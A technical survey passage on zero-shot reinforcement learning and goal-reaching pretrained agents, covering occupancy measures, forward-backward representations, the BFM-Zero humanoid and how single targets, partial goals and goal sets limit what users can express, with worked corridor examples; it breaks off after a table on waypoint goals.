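# Trade-offs, priorities and multiple objectives in goal-reaching pretrained agents

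## Agents trained before anyone names a task

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent acts in an environment, a reward function scores what happens, and training shifts the agent towards behaviour that scores higher. A designer usually chooses the reward function before training, so a new task requires a new round of training. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, the agent first learns how the environment responds to its actions, without being given a task. A user can then name a task, and the agent attempts it without further training. In *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) use the term "behavioral foundation model" for such an agent when it produces approximately optimal behaviour for a large class of reward functions. It is also called a zero-shot agent.

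Users can specify a task with a target state, a reward function or, in some systems, a sentence. Their preferences over outcomes or ways of behaving may not fit any of these forms well. For example, a user may want a robot to cross a room quickly, but only if it doesn't knock over a lamp. If the only available instruction is "be at the far wall", the user can't tell the robot to avoid the lamp. How much of a preference the agent can act on depends on what it stored during pretraining and on the form in which it accepts a task.

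### States, policies and the occupancy measure

A state describes everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. For a robot, this includes the positions and velocities of its joints. An action is a choice available to the agent in a state. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The return of a run is the sum of its discounted rewards, where the reward at step t is multiplied by γᵗ and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now. The value of a policy is its expected return from a given state, and its Q-value is the expected return when the agent takes a particular action in that state and then follows the policy.

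The occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each state, with later visits discounted in the same way:

M(s, s′) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(the agent is in s′ at step t, having started in s).

Much of the literature calls this quantity the "successor measure" when it starts from a given state, or from a given state and first action.

We can illustrate the arithmetic with a three-state world that Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) use to test learning algorithms in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* From the start state, the agent can stay, go left or go right. Once it is in the left or right state, it never leaves. With γ = 0.9, the occupancy measures from the start state are as follows.

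| Policy in the start state | Start | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Go left | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Go right | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Go left with probability 1/3, right with probability 2/3 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

In the second row, the agent is at the start for step 0, which counts 1, and on the left for every later step, which together count 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. Every row adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. Zheng and colleagues multiply the measure by (1 − γ), which turns each row into a probability distribution, but the unscaled version is easier to read as discounted time.

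Suppose the left state gives a reward of 2 per step and the right state gives 1. A policy's value is the sum of the entries in its row, each multiplied by the reward of that state. Going left has a value of 18, going right 9, and the mixed policy 2 × 3 + 1 × 6 = 12. The environment's dynamics affect the value only through M, and the task affects it only through the rewards. An agent that has learned M for a policy can therefore score that policy on any reward function, including one nobody had thought of during training. Because the score is linear in M, it cannot express objectives that are nonlinear differentiable functions of the occupancy measure, which are called general utilities.

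### Training on targets

The oldest way to prepare an agent for unknown tasks is to restrict the tasks to reaching a target state. A goal-conditioned policy takes the current state s and a target state g, and returns an action. During training the target changes from run to run, and the reward is 1 when the agent is in g and 0 otherwise. The expected return equals M(s, g), the discounted time that the agent spends at the target, so the policy learns to arrive early and, if the run continues, to stay there. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2024) bases its training on this identity. Its value function is trained as a classifier that, given a state and an action, distinguishes a state that came later in the same run from states that came from other runs.

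An untrained agent seldom reaches its assigned target, so hindsight relabelling treats each run as a successful attempt at whatever state the agent did reach. Bortkiewicz and colleagues trace the idea back to 1993. In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) trained a standard goal-conditioned learner on the arcade game Ms. Pacman, and it failed completely until they added hindsight relabelling.

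After training, the user of a goal-conditioned policy can change only the goal, g. Touati and Ollivier point out that learning to reach every state does not teach the agent to reach the nearest of several targets, or to reach one target while avoiding forbidden states. The network may well contain the knowledge of the environment that these tasks require, but the user cannot specify them through g.

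### Successor features

A second approach lets the user supply a reward function, provided that it has a particular form. A designer chooses d numerical features of a state, φ(s), for instance a robot's forward speed and the height of its head. Any reward that is a weighted sum of these features, r(s) = φ(s)ᵀw, then corresponds to a list of d weights w. The successor features of a policy are the expected discounted sums of the features while the agent follows it:

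ψ(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ], starting from state s with action a.

The policy's Q-value for the reward is ψ(s, a)ᵀw. This is the same calculation as in the three-state world, with features in place of states. If φ has one entry per state, equal to 1 when the agent is in that state and 0 otherwise, then ψ is a row of the occupancy measure.

Besides scoring policies, the agent must find a good one. One method keeps a library of policies together with their successor features. When a new w arrives, the agent computes the Q-values of every policy in the library and, in each state, takes the action with the highest Q-value under any of them. The combined policy does at least as well as every policy in the library, although it may fall short of the optimum. Universal successor features avoid this search by making w an input of the network, ψ(s, a, w). The policy for each w is trained to maximise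 ψ(s, a, w)ᵀw, so the agent can get a policy for a new w directly.

Both versions require someone to choose φ before the tasks are known. In *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) also note that when φ and ψ have separate training objectives, nothing ensures that the network can estimate the features' long-run sums well.

### The forward-backward representation

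Touati and Ollivier's forward-backward (FB) representation removes the designer's choice by learning the features and their long-run sums together. It has two learned functions. The forward function F(s, a, z) describes where the agent is heading when it starts from state s with action a and then follows policy number z. The backward function B(s′) describes how the agent gets to s′. Both return a vector of d numbers, and z is a vector of the same length. Training aims at two conditions:

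1. The product of the two functions gives the occupancy measure of each policy: M(s, a, s′) = F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′) · ρ(s′), where ρ(s′) is the share of the training data in state s′. Papers often abbreviate this to M = FᵀB.
2. Policy π_z takes, in each state, the action with the largest F(s, a, z)ᵀz.

Neither condition includes a reward. The algorithm learns from a consistency rule that every occupancy measure satisfies: the discounted time spent in s′ from now on equals the present step (if the agent is in s′ now) plus γ times the discounted time spent in s′ from the next state on. The algorithm draws random values of z, takes transitions from the data, and adjusts F and B until the two sides of the rule are equal.

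When a user supplies a reward function, the agent turns it into a reward embedding,

z = E[ r(s) B(s) ],

which is the average, over states from the training data, of B(s) weighted by the reward there. It then follows π_z. Touati and Ollivier prove that if both conditions hold exactly, this policy is optimal, and they prove it for every bounded reward function.

The proof starts from the Q-value of π_z for reward r, which is the occupancy measure multiplied by the reward and summed over states. By condition 1, this sum equals F(s, a, z)ᵀ E[r(s′)B(s′)]. If z is the embedding of r, the expectation equals z, so the Q-value is F(s, a, z)ᵀz. By condition 2, π_z maximises this quantity, so it takes the best action according to its own Q-values in every state. Any policy that does this is optimal, by a standard result of dynamic programming.

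The three-state world has an exact solution that you can check by hand. Suppose the training data covers the three states equally, and B(s) is a vector with a 3 in the position of state s and zeros elsewhere. The embedding is then the list of rewards, which for the earlier task is z = (0, 2, 1). At the start state, F for "left" is (1, 9, 0) and F for "right" is (1, 0, 9), so their scores are 18 and 9. For "stay", F is (1.9, 8.1, 0), because the agent spends one step in place and then follows π_z to the left, which gives a score of 16.2. The agent goes left because that action has the highest score. The "stay" case shows why F needs z as an input, since where the agent goes after staying depends on its task.

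A single target is the special case where the reward is 1 in state g and 0 elsewhere. The embedding is then ρ(g)B(g), and since multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change the best policy, the agent can use z = B(g). In the example, the target "right" gives z = (0, 0, 3), with scores of 0 for left, 27 for right and 24.3 for staying. An exact FB agent can therefore do everything an ideal goal-conditioned policy can, and its input can also encode rewards that no single target expresses. Dropping ρ(g) matters when one embedding combines two targets. Setting z = B(g₁) + B(g₂) is equivalent to a reward of 1/ρ(g₁) in g₁ and 1/ρ(g₂) in g₂, so a user who meant to treat the two equally has favoured the one that is rarer in the training data.

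### What the theorem requires

For a finite environment, Touati and Ollivier show that an exact representation exists if d is at least the number of states times the number of actions. Zheng and colleagues prove the converse, that a smaller d cannot represent the occupancy measures of state-action pairs exactly. (This limit does not apply to the three-dimensional solution above, because its rewards depend only on the state.) No real robot meets the requirement on d, so some rewards must be lost. But Touati and Ollivier's guarantee weakens gradually as the approximation gets worse. If the product FᵀB differs from the true density by at most ε on average, the policy's shortfall is at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward. With γ = 0.99, this bound is 300ε times the largest reward, which is useful only when ε is very small.

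Reaching targets can require a much smaller dimension d than optimizing rewards in general. On a ring of k positions, where the agent can step either way or stay, Touati and Ollivier construct F and B with d = 2 such that z = B(g) gives the optimal policy for every target g, however large k is. They place the positions on a circle and score each action by how near it brings the agent to the target. This construction doesn't reproduce the occupancy measure, so it has no guarantee for other rewards. Success on targets is therefore weak evidence about performance on other tasks. In experiments with a simulated robot arm and Ms. Pacman, FB's success at reaching targets rose with d, and at its best dimension it matched goal-conditioned baselines.

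Training may not find a good pair F and B. The policies depend on F, and F must predict where those policies lead, so each changes as the other learns. Zheng and colleagues show that this circularity defeats the usual proof of convergence, though the algorithm might still converge. More worrying, in their experiment on the three-state world, FB's estimate of the ratio underlying its occupancy measure was still off by about 0.04 after 100,000 gradient steps, and its policies still differed measurably from the optimal ones. Their alternative, one-step FB, learns the occupancy measure of a single fixed policy, the one that collected the data, and then improves on that policy once for each task. Its errors in the same world fell below one in ten million within 40,000 steps. Across ten robotics domains it raised average performance by 24%, but the results were uneven. The score on a four-legged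 robot rose from 246 to 645, while the score on a two-legged walker fell from 400 to 379. One-step FB also loses the optimality theorem, since a single improvement may not be enough to reach the best policy.

Di Ventura and colleagues classify such methods by what they learn and by whether they use rewards in training. Direct methods take the task as an input and learn the values of optimal behaviour, whereas compositional methods learn an intermediate quantity, such as occupancy, and combine it with the reward afterwards. Training is reward-free if it uses no reward signal, and pseudo reward-free if it uses made-up rewards that contain no information about the user's eventual task.

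| Method | What pretraining stores | Form of the task | Representation | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned policy | Best behaviour for each target | Target state g | Direct | Pseudo reward-free |
| Successor features with a policy library | Feature sums for each policy | Weights w | Compositional | Reward-free |
| Universal successor features | Feature sums for policies indexed by w | Weights w | Compositional | Pseudo reward-free |
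| FB | F and B for policies indexed by z | Reward embedding z | Compositional | Pseudo reward-free |
| One-step FB | F and B for one fixed policy | Reward embedding z | Compositional | Reward-free |

The last four rows are linear reward representations, which express the task as a vector and make the value of any given policy linear in that vector. Di Ventura and colleagues also compared the sources of error in a grid world of 104 states, small enough to compute every quantity exactly. Successor features lost accuracy by approximating the reward with the chosen features. FB avoided that error but introduced another by factorising the occupancy measure imperfectly. The two methods had similar total error.

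### BFM-Zero, a humanoid that takes three kinds of prompt

In *BFM-Zero*, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied the FB method to a physical robot, the Unitree G1 humanoid. The robot has 29 joints, and the policy sets a target position for each of them 50 times a second. They trained the policy in simulation, extending an algorithm that Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, had developed for simulated bodies. The algorithm steers the learned policies towards recorded human movement, for which Li and colleagues used 40 motion recordings, each several minutes long.

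All prompts end up as a vector z for one and the same policy:

- For a pose s, the prompt is z = B(s).
- For a motion, the prompt changes at every step and is the sum of B over the next few poses in the recording.
- For a reward function, the prompt is the average of r(s)B(s) over states sampled from the training data.

Li and colleagues give examples of the third kind on their project page. One reward specifies a head height of 1.2 metres and a forward speed of 0.7 metres per second; another specifies one wrist above 1 metre and the other between 0.6 and 0.8 metres. They also had the robot walk backwards with its arms raised by adding an arm reward to a walking reward. They note that the rewards they used also contain soft constraints and regularisation terms, which the printed formulas omit.

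Reward prompts proved the most fragile. Li and colleagues compared the deployable policy with an idealised one that had full information about the simulator and never faced variations in its physics. The deployable policy was about 2% worse at tracking motions, 11% worse at reaching poses and 26% worse at maximising rewards. They attribute the larger drop on rewards partly to sparse rewards, which leave little room for error, and suspect that estimating z from a small random sample of varied training data also contributes. Different samples give different vectors, so the sample determines whatever the reward leaves open, and the user cannot control it. For the two-wrist reward, five samples produced five postures that all satisfied the formula but differed in the legs and right arm.

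BFM-Zero also departs from the theorem by training its policy to maximise more than F(s, a, z)ᵀz. Li and colleagues add a term for human-like movement and a term that penalises unsafe or physically damaging behaviour, each with a fixed weight. Both terms are probably necessary on real hardware, but they mean that the designers decide how to balance these concerns against the user's task before any user appears. A prompt cannot change the weights, so a user who would accept an ungainly walk in exchange for more speed can ask for speed but cannot reduce the emphasis on human-like movement.

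An agent may be capable of a behaviour even when a prompt fails to produce it. Sikchi and colleagues tested four pretrained methods on 64 tasks. They started from the embedding that each reward produced and searched nearby values of z, leaving the policy network unchanged. Performance rose by 10 to 40% within a few tens of practice episodes, so the agents already contained better policies than the ones the formula for z had selected. Li and colleagues found the same on their robot with a 4-kilogram load attached to its torso. The original prompt for standing on one leg led to a collision within 5 seconds, but a prompt found by search in simulation kept the robot balanced for more than 15. An agent can therefore fail to do what a user wants either because no z yields the desired behaviour or because the user's instruction does not lead to a z that does.

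### The kinds of wish

Users bring wishes of many kinds to such agents:

- Some care about only part of the target state, or would be content with any of several states.
- Some attach weights to a set of targets (a goal distribution), and can mean quite different things by the weights.
- A user may mind how the agent travels, and accept a slower route if it is safer.
- Several objectives may matter at once, each with a weight that fixes how much of one is worth giving up for another.
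- Under a strict priority, a lower objective counts only between options that tie on every higher one.
- A balanced compromise may be one that no set of weights would select.
- Two policies with the same average result can differ in how badly they sometimes go wrong, and a user may care about that.
- Certain states may be off limits, or some cost may have to stay under a stated budget whatever the reward.
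- Any of these wishes may reach the agent as an ordinary sentence, with the trade-off left partly unsaid.

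## What one target state leaves out

A goal-conditioned policy accepts only one kind of instruction, a target state g. Users who want something broader have to pick the target that brings the agent closest to it, and even the best target may not achieve everything they want.

To measure the cost, let U(π) be the value to the user of policy π from the start state, where U takes in everything the user cares about. Let π* be the best policy for the full wish, and let π_g be the policy that the agent follows when the user names g. The loss from naming g is

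L(g) = U(π*) − U(π_g).

The loss is zero when the agent happens to do what the user wanted while pursuing g, and positive otherwise. Poor training can also cause a loss, since π_g is what the agent actually does. The examples below assume the agent pursues its target perfectly, so any loss comes from the instruction.

### Two corridors

Suppose a robot must choose between two corridors, x and y. Each can lead to room A, room B or a blockage. Both take the same time, and the robot stays wherever it ends up. The user values A at 1, B at 0.8 and the blockage at 0.

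| Corridor | Ends at A | Ends at B | Blocked | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.60 |
| y | 55% | 40% | 5% | 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.87 |

If the user names A, the agent compares 60% with 55% and takes x. This loses 0.27, nearly a third of the available value. If the user names B, the agent compares 0% with 40%, takes y and loses nothing. The user therefore does better by naming the outcome they want less. Corridor y is better for anyone who values B at more than 0.125, so the result doesn't depend on B being worth exactly 0.8.

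The agent has learned enough to choose well. An exact FB agent given a reward of 1 in A and 0.8 in B would take y. But a user who can name only one target has to know the percentages in the table to see that B is the better choice, and pretraining was meant to teach the agent such things so the user didn't have to learn them.

Knowing the dynamics doesn't always help either. If we add a corridor z that leads to B half the time and to a blockage otherwise, z is worth 0.40. An agent with target B now takes z, for a loss of 0.47, and an agent with target A still takes x. Corridor y is still the best choice, but the agent doesn't take it with any target.

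The two corridors are equally long so that the exact meaning of "reach" makes no difference, but in general it does. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) scores a policy by the probability that it achieves the goal, whereas the occupancy measure also rewards arriving early and staying there. With γ = 0.9, a route that reaches A 60% of the time after two steps scores 0.6 × 0.81 = 0.49, and a route that reaches it 90% of the time after ten steps scores 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.31. An agent that maximises discounted time at A therefore takes the short route, while one that maximises the probability of arrival takes the long one. *A tale of two goals* (2025) points out that whether arrival should end the task also depends on the task, since a robot that balances a pole has to keep it upright. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill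 Learning via Control-Maximization* (2026) proves that several formal versions of goal-reaching share optimal policies under certain conditions. Where the optimal policies differ, the designers have already chosen which version the agent uses before the user names a target.

### Where the loss comes from

In the corridor example, the user loses value because the agent treats all failures alike. Its reward is 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere, so it gets the same reward in room B as at the blockage. Hindsight relabelling, as described in *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025), doesn't correct this. When a run ends at the blockage, the agent learns how to get there but not how much worse the blockage is than room B.

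Some designers instead use a graded reward, such as the negative distance between the current state and the target, an example given in *Self-supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-centric Representations* (2020). The agent then earns more reward for ending closer to the target. But a state's distance from the target needn't match how the user would rank it. A cup that a robot releases two centimetres past the edge of a table is very close to its target, but it is about to fall and break. Graded rewards may also make the agent worse at reaching the target. In *Why Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Works*, Lawrence and Mesbah (2025) derive a gap between the best policies for classical objectives, which are often quadratic, and those for the goal-reaching reward. They use this gap to explain why dense rewards, which give feedback at every step, can perform poorly.

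A single target state also leaves out a second thing, the route. The score M(s, g) depends on when the agent is at g, so two routes with the same arrival times score the same even if the robot knocks over a lamp on one of them. Trading speed against safety depends on path costs, which this score doesn't include. A user might try to control the route with a series of waypoints, but the agent then pursues each one without regard to the next. It may reach the first so fast that it can't make the turn towards the second. In *Zero-Shot Offline Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025) identify this problem in methods that imitate a demonstration as a sequence of goals, where actions that serve the current goal can undermine the long-term objective. They instead optimise the occupancy of the whole behaviour directly.

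A target state can also contain too much information, because it fixes every variable, including those the user doesn't care about. *DisCo RL* (Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that packs items into a box. The task depends on where the items are relative to the box, so many states complete it. A user who specifies one of those states also tells the robot where to put the box.

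Extra details in a target state can change which policy the agent chooses. Suppose a user wants a cup on a table and gives the agent a photograph of the finished scene that also shows a chair. A direct policy puts the cup on the table 95% of the time but usually bumps the chair, so the whole scene matches the photograph only 10% of the time. A cautious policy puts the cup on the table 60% of the time and matches the whole scene 55% of the time. The agent chooses the cautious policy because it is more likely to match the whole scene, which lowers the user's chance of getting the cup on the table by 35 percentage points.

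Designers often avoid this by leaving some variables out of the goal, such as by specifying only an object's location. Nasiriany and colleagues object that this takes manual effort and insight and is very difficult when states are images. Partial goals and sets of acceptable states address the problem more generally. Learned representations can remove some details automatically. In *Dual Goal Representations*, Park, Mann and Levine (2025) describe a goal by how long it takes to reach it from every other state. They prove that this description contains enough information for optimal goal-reaching and can filter out exogenous noise, meaning variation unrelated to the agent's actions. It improved performance across 20 tasks. A flickering light in the photograph would probably drop out of such a description, but the chair would remain because the robot can move it and moving it takes time.

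Finally, the instruction includes no fallback for a target that the agent can't reach. If M(s, g) = 0 under every policy, then every policy is optimal. *Goal-conditioned GFlowNets for Controllable Multi-Objective Molecular Design* (2023) shows the same effect in GFlowNets, generative models that learn to produce objects with a probability proportional to their reward. Here the objects are molecules, and a goal is a region of the space of desired properties. For an infeasible goal, the model receives only rewards of 0 during training and returns molecules drawn uniformly at random. The proposed remedy is a table that tracks which goals seem feasible, so that training can concentrate on those.

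The paper notes that the useless molecules do no harm, because a chemist can filter them out afterwards. A robot's user doesn't have that option once the robot has moved. The table also doesn't specify what the agent should do instead. If a user asks for a cup to be put on a shelf that turns out to be too high, they might want it on the table under the shelf, or they might prefer that the robot leave it alone, and the target is the same in both cases.

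### When one target is enough

There is a simple bound on the loss when the user cares only about the final outcome. Scale the values so that the best outcome, g, is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0, and let b be the value of the second-best outcome. Let p be the highest probability with which any policy reaches g. An agent with target g achieves p, so its policy is worth at least p. No policy can be worth more than p + (1 − p)b, which would require reaching g as often as possible and the second-best outcome every other time. Therefore

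L(g) ≤ (1 − p) · b.

For target A in the corridor example, the bound is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the loss was 0.27. If the agent could reach A 99% of the time, the loss could not exceed 0.008. The loss also approaches 0 as b does, because a user who considers every alternative worthless values all failures equally, as the agent does. So a user loses little by naming one target if the agent can reach it reliably or if no alternative is acceptable, provided that they don't mind the route or the extra details. Many tasks for laboratory robot arms meet these conditions.

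### Goal inference and the case for single targets

Some researchers use "goal" much more broadly than to mean a target state. *Diversity Progress for Goal Selection in Discriminability-Motivated RL* (2024) defines a goal as any parameter of a reward function, so any behaviour that maximises some reward counts as pursuing a goal. That is true by definition and doesn't change what a user can express by naming a state.

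Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2025) write in the abstract of *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning that "many useful tasks can be summarized by a single goal state". They argue that navigation and manipulation are naturally about reaching states, and that adding velocities and accelerations to the state extends the approach to more complex behaviour. Even cooking from a recipe might correspond to a sufficiently detailed state. An agent restricted to such tasks also has far less to learn than one that must prepare for every reward function.

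Their method lets an agent imitate a single demonstration without further training. During pretraining, the agent estimates how densely it has visited each region, picks the state in its memory that looks least familiar by that estimate, and practises reaching it. It learns from these attempts with the same kind of classifier-based value function as Bortkiewicz and colleagues use, plus a bonus for varied behaviour. A second network learns to infer the target of a run by training on the agent's own practice runs, for which the target is known. At test time, this network infers the demonstrator's target and the agent pursues it.

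A demonstrator may spend more time getting to a target than at it, so time spent in each state isn't enough to infer the target. Wantlin and colleagues point out that someone who flies for six hours to attend a three-hour wedding doesn't like flights twice as much as weddings. They prove that their method infers the right distribution over targets by accounting for how hard each target is to reach. They also prove that the usual way to imitate with an FB agent, which adds up B(s) over the demonstrated states, can fail. In their counterexample, a demonstrator tries to leave state 1 for state 2 and succeeds with probability ½ at each step. If γ is below 2/3, the demonstrator spends more discounted time in state 1, so the FB agent infers that state 1 is more rewarding and stays there. With a more typical γ of 0.99, the same failure occurs only if the attempt to leave succeeds about 1% of the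 time or less. An FB agent given the correct reward would not make this mistake, so the fault lies in the rule for inferring reward from demonstrations.

The main experiments used simulated robots with these tasks:

- A two-jointed arm moves its tip to a point (Reacher).
- A larger arm pushes an object to a location (Pusher).
- A four-legged robot walks to a position (Ant).

Wantlin and colleagues trained an expert on the true distribution of test targets, sampled 2,000 targets, and had the expert demonstrate each one. They scored each imitator by its return as a fraction of the expert's. One baseline, which copied the action from the most similar demonstrated state, performed adequately on Reacher but scored below 20% in the more complex environments. Goal inference beat this baseline and FB in every environment and scored nearly perfectly on Reacher.

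The comparison with FB mostly shows that reaching targets is easier to learn than maximising arbitrary rewards. When Wantlin and colleagues gave the FB agent the target their own method had inferred, it improved but still fell short. They suggest that FB had to explore more because it was learning to maximise any reward, and they note that FB methods usually train on an existing dataset, which this agent did not have. They trained each type of policy with a single random seed, so the results don't show how much the gap would vary between training runs.

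Further tests used experts trained with ordinary rewards, one to run at a minimum forward speed and one to jump to a target height. Goal inference came closer than FB to the experts' performance on both tasks. To make this possible, Wantlin and colleagues expanded the target from a position in the plane to a three-dimensional position and velocity, and increased training from 30 million to 600 million steps. They conclude that the approach can handle more complex rewards if the goal space is expanded to capture the task.

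These tests include the wishes for which a single target works best. The goals for Ant and Pusher specify only a position or a few other chosen variables, so the designers had already removed most of the irrelevant details. Wantlin and colleagues report that the agents can reach and stay at every target in the three main tasks, which makes p close to 1. No task has a second-best outcome with its own value, a route that matters for its own sake, or an unreachable target for which the user would want a particular substitute. The main tasks are also scored by the goal-reaching reward, so the score couldn't reflect a loss from ignoring such preferences. The results support the claim that many useful tasks fit a single target, but they don't show how many of users' actual wishes do.

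An idealised form of goal inference would help in the corridor example. Suppose a demonstrator who knows the odds takes corridor y. Someone who wanted A would have taken x, so the method infers B and the agent takes y, without the user having to know which target to name. When corridor z is also available, however, y is not the best choice for either target. It is 5 percentage points worse than the best corridor for reaching A and 10 points worse for reaching B, so the method infers A and the agent takes x.

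In principle, a larger state space could fix this as well. Zheng, Bastankhah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Maximize Rewards via Reaching Goals*, prove that any reward-maximisation problem is equivalent to reaching one target in a modified environment. They rescale the reward to lie between 0 and 1 and add two states, success and failure, which the agent can never leave. At each step, the agent continues as before with probability γ. Otherwise, it moves to success with probability r(s, a) and to failure with probability 1 − r(s, a). The probability of entering success on step t + 1 is then (1 − γ)γᵗ times the expected reward at step t. These probabilities sum to the original return multiplied by (1 − γ), so the policy most likely to reach success also has the highest return.

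The equivalent change in the corridors is to let A lead to success every time, B 80% of the time, and the blockage never. The probability of success is then 0.60 through x and 0.87 through y, so an agent whose only target is success takes y.

The conversion makes learning harder in practice. Zheng, Bastankhah and colleagues tested it on Cliff Walking, a grid of 48 states with a reward of 0 at the goal, −100 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. Ordinary Q-learning quickly reached a 100% success rate on the original problem, and four goal-reaching methods had difficulty matching it on the converted one. Rescaling turns the rewards for the goal, an ordinary square and the cliff into 1, 0.99 and 0, so a run that stops at the goal is only one percentage point more likely to end in success than one that stops on an ordinary square. The agent has to detect that difference through random transitions. Hindsight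 relabelling didn't seem to help, because success and failure aren't among the original states. In a second environment, where an agent swims up a river despite a distracting reward, the goal-reaching method was slower on short rivers but did as well or better on long ones.

For a pretrained agent, the bigger difficulty is that the conversion builds the user's values into the environment, so the designers must know those values before pretraining starts. Suppose the designers give B a value of 0.8, but a later user values it at 0.1. That user should go through x, which is worth 0.60, rather than y, which is worth 0.59, but an agent whose target is success would still take y.

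## Partial goals and sets of acceptable goals

A partial goal fixes the values of some state variables and leaves the rest free. For example, a user can specify where a cup should be on a table and leave out the chair if they don't care where it is. A goal set G is any collection of states, and the agent succeeds if it reaches any one of them. Every partial goal is also a goal set, made up of all states that have the fixed values. In the example, the set contains every state with the cup at the specified spot, wherever the chair and the robot's arm are.

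Not every goal set is a partial goal. "Room A or room B" is a goal set, but fixing the room variable allows only one of the rooms, and leaving it free also allows the blockage. The packing task from Nasiriany and colleagues has the same difficulty, because fixing the position of only the item or only the box doesn't capture the task, and fixing both is too restrictive.

### How the agent receives a set

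Designers often allow partial goals by choosing a goal space by hand. A function φ extracts the variables that matter from each state, the user sets a target value for them, and the agent succeeds when φ(s) comes within a small tolerance of that target. In an example from *Probabilistic Curriculum Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a robot's state includes x, y and z, but the goal specifies only x and z. The designers choose φ before training, so a user can't later ask an agent trained on positions to put a cup in a particular orientation.

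A mask lets the user make this choice when giving the task. In *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026) give the agent a reference state and a mask that marks each state variable as 1 if it must match the reference or 0 if it is free. During training, the algorithm takes a reference state from the data, often one from later in the same run, and draws a random mask. It replaces the free variables in the goal input with placeholders and counts a success if the average squared difference over the other variables is small enough. This extends hindsight relabelling to sets. A run that reached state s also reached every set containing s, so a single run provides examples for many masks. If the environment involves chance, the run shows that the agent can reach those sets but not how often it would.

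Vélez García and colleagues applied this method to five existing learning algorithms, using recorded data from OGBench, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks. On tasks that involve moving objects, agents trained to match full states had an average success rate of 24.5%. Masks raised this to 55.0%, close to the 60.6% of agents trained on exactly the variables used for scoring. In point mazes, where the state contains little besides the position, all three approaches scored between 47% and 48%. The improvement therefore seems to come from ignoring irrelevant variables. Depending on the mask, a single network could also pursue a target position for the cube, a target orientation for the cube or a target position for the robot's gripper, but it still had difficulty when the mask required both the position and the orientation of the cube.

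(The word "mask" has another meaning in *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where it is a binary image that marks the target object in the camera's view.)

A set like "A or B" requires an indicator reward, which is 1 in every member of the set and 0 elsewhere. Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2023), in *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, define every goal as a set of states with such a reward, though their agent can only receive sets that correspond to a point in its goal space. An FB agent accepts an indicator reward for any set. Its embedding is

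z = Σ ρ(g) B(g), summed over the members g of G,

and an exact agent then maximises its discounted time in the set. Unlike with a single target, the user can't drop the factor ρ(g).

### The chance of reaching a set

Let P_π(g) be the probability that policy π reaches state g, and P_π(G) the probability that it reaches at least one member of G. Any run that reaches a member has reached the set, so P_π(G) ≥ P_π(g) for every policy and every member. This applies in particular to the member that the agent can reach most reliably and to the best policy for reaching it. Therefore

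max_π P_π(G) ≥ max over g in G of max_π P_π(g).

In the two-corridor example, the most likely member of {A, B} is A, which the robot reaches 60% of the time through x. Through y, it reaches one of the two rooms 95% of the time. The gap can be much larger, but the probability of reaching a set of k states is at most k times the probability of reaching its most likely member, because it can't exceed the sum of the members' probabilities. A door that leads to one of k rooms with equal probability achieves this maximum, since each room has a probability of 1/k and the set has a probability of 1.

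In a deterministic world, an agent that accepts only single targets can still reach a set as quickly as possible if the user names the set's nearest member, because the fastest route to the set ends there. The user or the agent needs to know which member is nearest, which may require a search if the set is large.

This argument doesn't cover what happens after the agent arrives. An aircraft that can't hover may spend more time in an acceptable region by circling within it than by returning to any one point. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) uses a definition from control theory that allows this, because it requires the system to reach a region and stay there. A looser, probabilistic version requires the system to reach the region in the limit with probability at least 1 − ε from every initial state.

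When outcomes depend on chance, choosing a member in advance can fail because the best policy for the set may lead to different members on different runs. Adding up the agent's scores for the individual members can also fail, because the sum may count the same successful run more than once. In the corridor example, the sum is correct, giving 0.60 for x and 0.95 for y. But suppose another corridor is blocked half the time and otherwise leads to a junction where the robot can choose either room. It scores 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B, so its total of 1.0 beats y, even though the robot would reach the set only half the time. The sum counts each successful run twice, once as if the robot turned towards A at the junction and once as if it turned towards B. In general, the agent needs a value for the set itself, which an exact FB agent obtains from the embedding above.

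### When the member reached affects the next goal

Users and planners sometimes specify a set of acceptable goals as a step towards another goal. A waypoint given as a position leaves the robot's heading and speed free, but some headings may make the next waypoint impossible to reach. Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud study this problem in *A tale of two goals*. In their main test, a simulated car moves through a hallway at constant speed and the agent can only steer. The car reaches a waypoint when it comes within a distance of 0.1, at any heading, and it stays stuck if it hits a wall. A planner with a handmade map supplies waypoints along the shortest path. The 2025 version of the paper compares four agents that use the same learning algorithm but see different goals.

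| Goals the agent sees | Success across five destinations |
|---|---|
| Final destination only | Slightly more than half |
| Current waypoint only | 20% |
| Current and next waypoints | All |
| Current waypoint and final destination | All |

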